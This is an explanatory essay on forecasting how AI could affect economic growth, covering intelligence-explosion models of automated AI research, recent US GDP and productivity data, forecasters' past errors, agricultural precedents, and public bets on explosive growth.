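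Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, which is a strong argument that a fully automated economy could grow very fast. But this argument assumes that their share stays constant. If nothing can easily replace some resource, its share rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply, and the shortage eventually stops growth. Machines also take time to build. The model in *GATE* (2025) adds a cost for expanding factories and computing capacity quickly, and lets users include a fixed input such as land. The paper also lists gaps in the model, which treats computing power as the main input to AI progress and leaves out limits on training data.

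For a ten-year forecast, the number of chips matters mainly if AI can do whole jobs in most of the economy. Otherwise more chips produce more of the same cognitive work, and its price falls.

### When AI research feeds on itself

AI systems already do much of the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

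An intelligence explosion, in their usage, is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It could happen through software alone, because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and make. Whether the acceleration continues depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows when *r* is below 1.

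Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They list possible constraints: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a fixed time, such as long training runs. Agriculture is one of their examples of diminishing returns, because farm researchers have needed more and more labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

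Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on those tasks. An explosion with a fixed number of chips and researchers requires both of these to be above 1:

efficiency returns = *λη* / *β*

capability returns = *λμ* / ((1 − *σ*)*β*)

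Here *η* measures how much improvements in AI technology raise efficiency, and *μ* measures how much they shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. *β* measures how fast further progress gets harder. *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

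| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

An estimate of 1.07 means that each time total research effort to date doubles, a fixed stock of chips can do 2.1 times as much research. At the low end of the range, it can do 1.4 times as much, and progress slows. Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

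The estimate uses a *σ* of 0.61. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 and all else unchanged, capability returns would fall to about 1.9, which is still above 1. The weak-links objection therefore matters less for AI research than for the whole economy, at least in this model. The model's main weakness is that it includes only the chips that run AI researchers, and leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments and for training new models. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence rules out a software-driven explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they need to.

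### Whether faster AI research would speed up the economy

Even an intelligence explosion might take a long time to show up in GDP. Chan and colleagues, who are concerned mainly about its risks, accept that AI better than people at everything may not greatly speed up technology in general. Scientists would still have to run physical experiments, and firms would still have to set up supply chains and comply with regulations. Plant breeders faced a similar limit, because even a breeder with perfect judgement had to wait for plants to grow.

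Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions an earlier step, the inference from faster AI research to progress in other fields. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. It relies on evidence from the evaluation group METR that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli replies that this evidence concerns only AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that somebody first has to collect. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration.

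Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. Fully automating production raises the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, because machines can then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* likewise finds that the cost disease can prevent explosive growth even when AI produces the new ideas. Although Epoch AI is relatively optimistic about growth, its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the largest gains will come from using AI throughout the economy.

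The best reply is that AI could speed up the research needed to remove these obstacles. If it greatly sped up robotics, the physical work that now limits growth could be automated sooner than the past pace of robotics suggests. The farm record can't be used to test that possibility, so a forecaster should give it a separate probability instead of using it to raise the base rate.

### Checking against current data

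American economic growth showed no break from its trend through the end of 2025. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, reports that GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, and by 2.2 percent over the following year. Growth fell to an annualised 1.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because of federal cuts and a government shutdown.

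These figures fit a forecast of at most an extra half percentage point of growth a year. They do not rule out a surge that starts later, but a late start makes a high average harder to reach. If income grows by 2 percent a year for the next four years, it must then grow by almost 25 percent a year for six years to match a decade of 15 percent annual growth.

Current data can also be wrong, as they were during the computer boom of the 1990s. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, May 2026) compares forecasts of American labour productivity with the outcomes, using the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters.

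| Forecast made in | Forecast for the next ten years, % a year | Outcome, % a year | Output per hour compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 1.5 | 2.1–2.7 | 6–12% higher |
| 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 11% lower |
| 2023 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Early 2026 | 1.8 | – | – |

The forecasters expected recent trends to continue and missed both turning points. Their error in the 1990s was partly due to poor data. Early in 1997 official figures put productivity growth at 0.8 percent for 1996 and 0.7 percent a year for the previous decade, so a forecast of 1.5 percent looked optimistic. Statisticians later revised the 1996 figure to 2.7 percent, partly because they began to count software as investment. The Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year projection from 1.15 percent in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001, by which time the boom was nearly over.

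The forecast fell in the first survey after ChatGPT's release and began its rise to 1.8 percent a year later. If the forecasters are wrong by as much as they were in the past, up to 1.2 points in either direction, productivity will grow by between 0.6 and 3.0 percent a year. This range is rough because the record contains only two clear turning points. Still, adding either past miss to a forecast of 1.8 percent would not bring growth to 5 percent, let alone 15.

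Forecasts of what AI can do have erred more consistently. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that people who forecast AI's abilities well have done much worse on politics and culture, and expects the economy to be similarly hard to predict. A forecaster should therefore give technologists' views more weight on what AI will be able to do than on how it will affect GDP.

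*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a recent survey of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in each group expected US GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2030, compared with 2.0 percent in official and private medium-run forecasts. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* notes that people may have given modest answers because the survey displayed historical data prominently and they stayed too close to it. Anyone who starts from a farm base rate runs the same risk. It helps to make a second forecast that starts from the tasks AI can do, as the share-times-saving formula does, and compare the two.

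### A worked range

The table combines the base rates with the adjustments for speed and for the share of the economy.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Tractors, 8.7% | HYVs, low end, 30% | HYVs, face value, 100% |
| Adjusted for AI's share of the economy | 17% | 30% | 100% |
| Years to take full effect | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Extra growth, points a year | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
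| Income per person after ten years (today = 100) | 126 | 139 | 172 |

The middle column also matches the tractor record if AI affects 60 percent of the economy. The high column is a generous forecast, because AI would need to match the full effect of the Green Revolution in less than half the time, in a rich country where few workers have much better jobs to move to.

The table leaves out an economy in which AI replaces people in most work. We can use Tadepalli's 49 percent to illustrate a separate estimate of the chance of explosive growth if we assume that an intelligence explosion produces AI that can do most human work. In their 2023 debate, Clancy put the probability of explosive growth once such AI exists at 10 to 20 percent, and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Multiplying by 49 percent gives 5 to 10 percent for Clancy and 32 percent for Besiroglu.

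Both results are probably too high for the next ten years, since neither man's estimate had a ten-year deadline and Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. But AI could learn to do most work without an explosion, which would raise the probability. The farm record offers very little evidence about any of these numbers, so anyone who changes them should not claim historical support.

### Common errors and how to spot them

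Many forecasts by analogy go wrong in one of five ways. Each has a counterpart in the farm data.

| Error | Farm example | Sign in an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reading labour productivity as output | From 1948 to 1960, American farm output per unit of labour rose about 90%, but output rose only about 21% | A trial result, such as "40% faster", appears as a growth forecast |
| Reading catch-up growth as frontier growth | HYVs moved workers into jobs that already existed and paid more | The precedent is a poor country that grew rich |
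| Counting only successes | Steam traction engines failed to replace horses | Every precedent is a famous invention |
| Choosing convenient dates | Farm TFP grew 4.4% a year in 1979–81 but 1.4% a year in 1948–2023 | A different start year changes the conclusion |
| Reading a sector's gain as a gain in GDP | Farm TFP growth of 3.3% a year added about 0.2 points to national growth in 1950 | The forecast does not multiply by the sector's share |

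Confusing catch-up growth with frontier growth is probably the most tempting of these errors, because fast growth has lasted for decades before. China grew quickly for a quarter of a century partly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. The United States has no richer country to copy, so it would need AI to create new methods. The Bennett School of Public Policy offers a better comparison, the spread of broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

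A forecaster can also cherry-pick in the opposite direction, by choosing only railways and computers as precedents because neither raised long-run growth.

### Moll's bet

Moll has bet money on his forecast, and the terms, given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)*, avoid several of these errors. His opponents win if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak and that peak is at least a year old. The bet is settled using official statistics, but only humans count as people, even if statisticians later include AI systems in the population.

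| Expects growth of 15% | Stake | Does not | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds, someone who puts the chance of such growth at 20 percent would expect to break even. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho that it is lower, so 20 percent may not be anyone's estimate. The stakes rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay an AI safety charity of MacAskill's choice.

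One year of 15 percent growth is a much weaker claim than ten years of it. The growth above a 2 percent trend would equal about a sixth of a Green Revolution, taken at face value. That is still 1.4 times what Steckel and White estimate tractors and related machines had added by 1954, and it would have to happen within one year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent in 2030, close to the bet's threshold.

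An earlier wager gives the optimists more time but sets a higher bar. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that in some year by 2043, world output would rise at least 30 percent above its previous peak. Barnett also wins if world energy consumption rises by the same amount, a condition that is useful if AI raises physical production faster than statisticians can measure it.

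### Why technologists and economists still disagree

More discussion has done little to narrow the gap. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, and the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

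The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI each spend 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's arguments. Their forecasts did not converge either.

Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people sensibly keep most of what they believed before. Someone who gives fast growth a 5 percent chance puts the odds at 1 to 19, and someone who gives it 25 percent puts them at 1 to 3. Evidence that is twice as likely if fast growth is coming as if it is not would raise the first person to 9.5 percent and the second to 40. To move the first person to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be more than six times as likely.

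Economic models rarely settle whether to expect steady or explosive growth, since the same model can give either depending on its inputs, as Jones and Tonetti's does. Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry may also extrapolate to the rest of the economy from their own workplaces, where AI has changed a great deal. Economists have spent their careers looking at a growth rate that hardly moved.

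The farm record is weak evidence for choosing between AI optimists and sceptics, because both already know that tractors left the national growth rate unchanged and both can explain it. Optimists can say that tractors worked in only one sector, and sceptics that other sectors held growth back. A year of 6 percent American growth by 2028, without a recession before it, would do more to change minds, because the optimists consider it likely and most sceptics do not.
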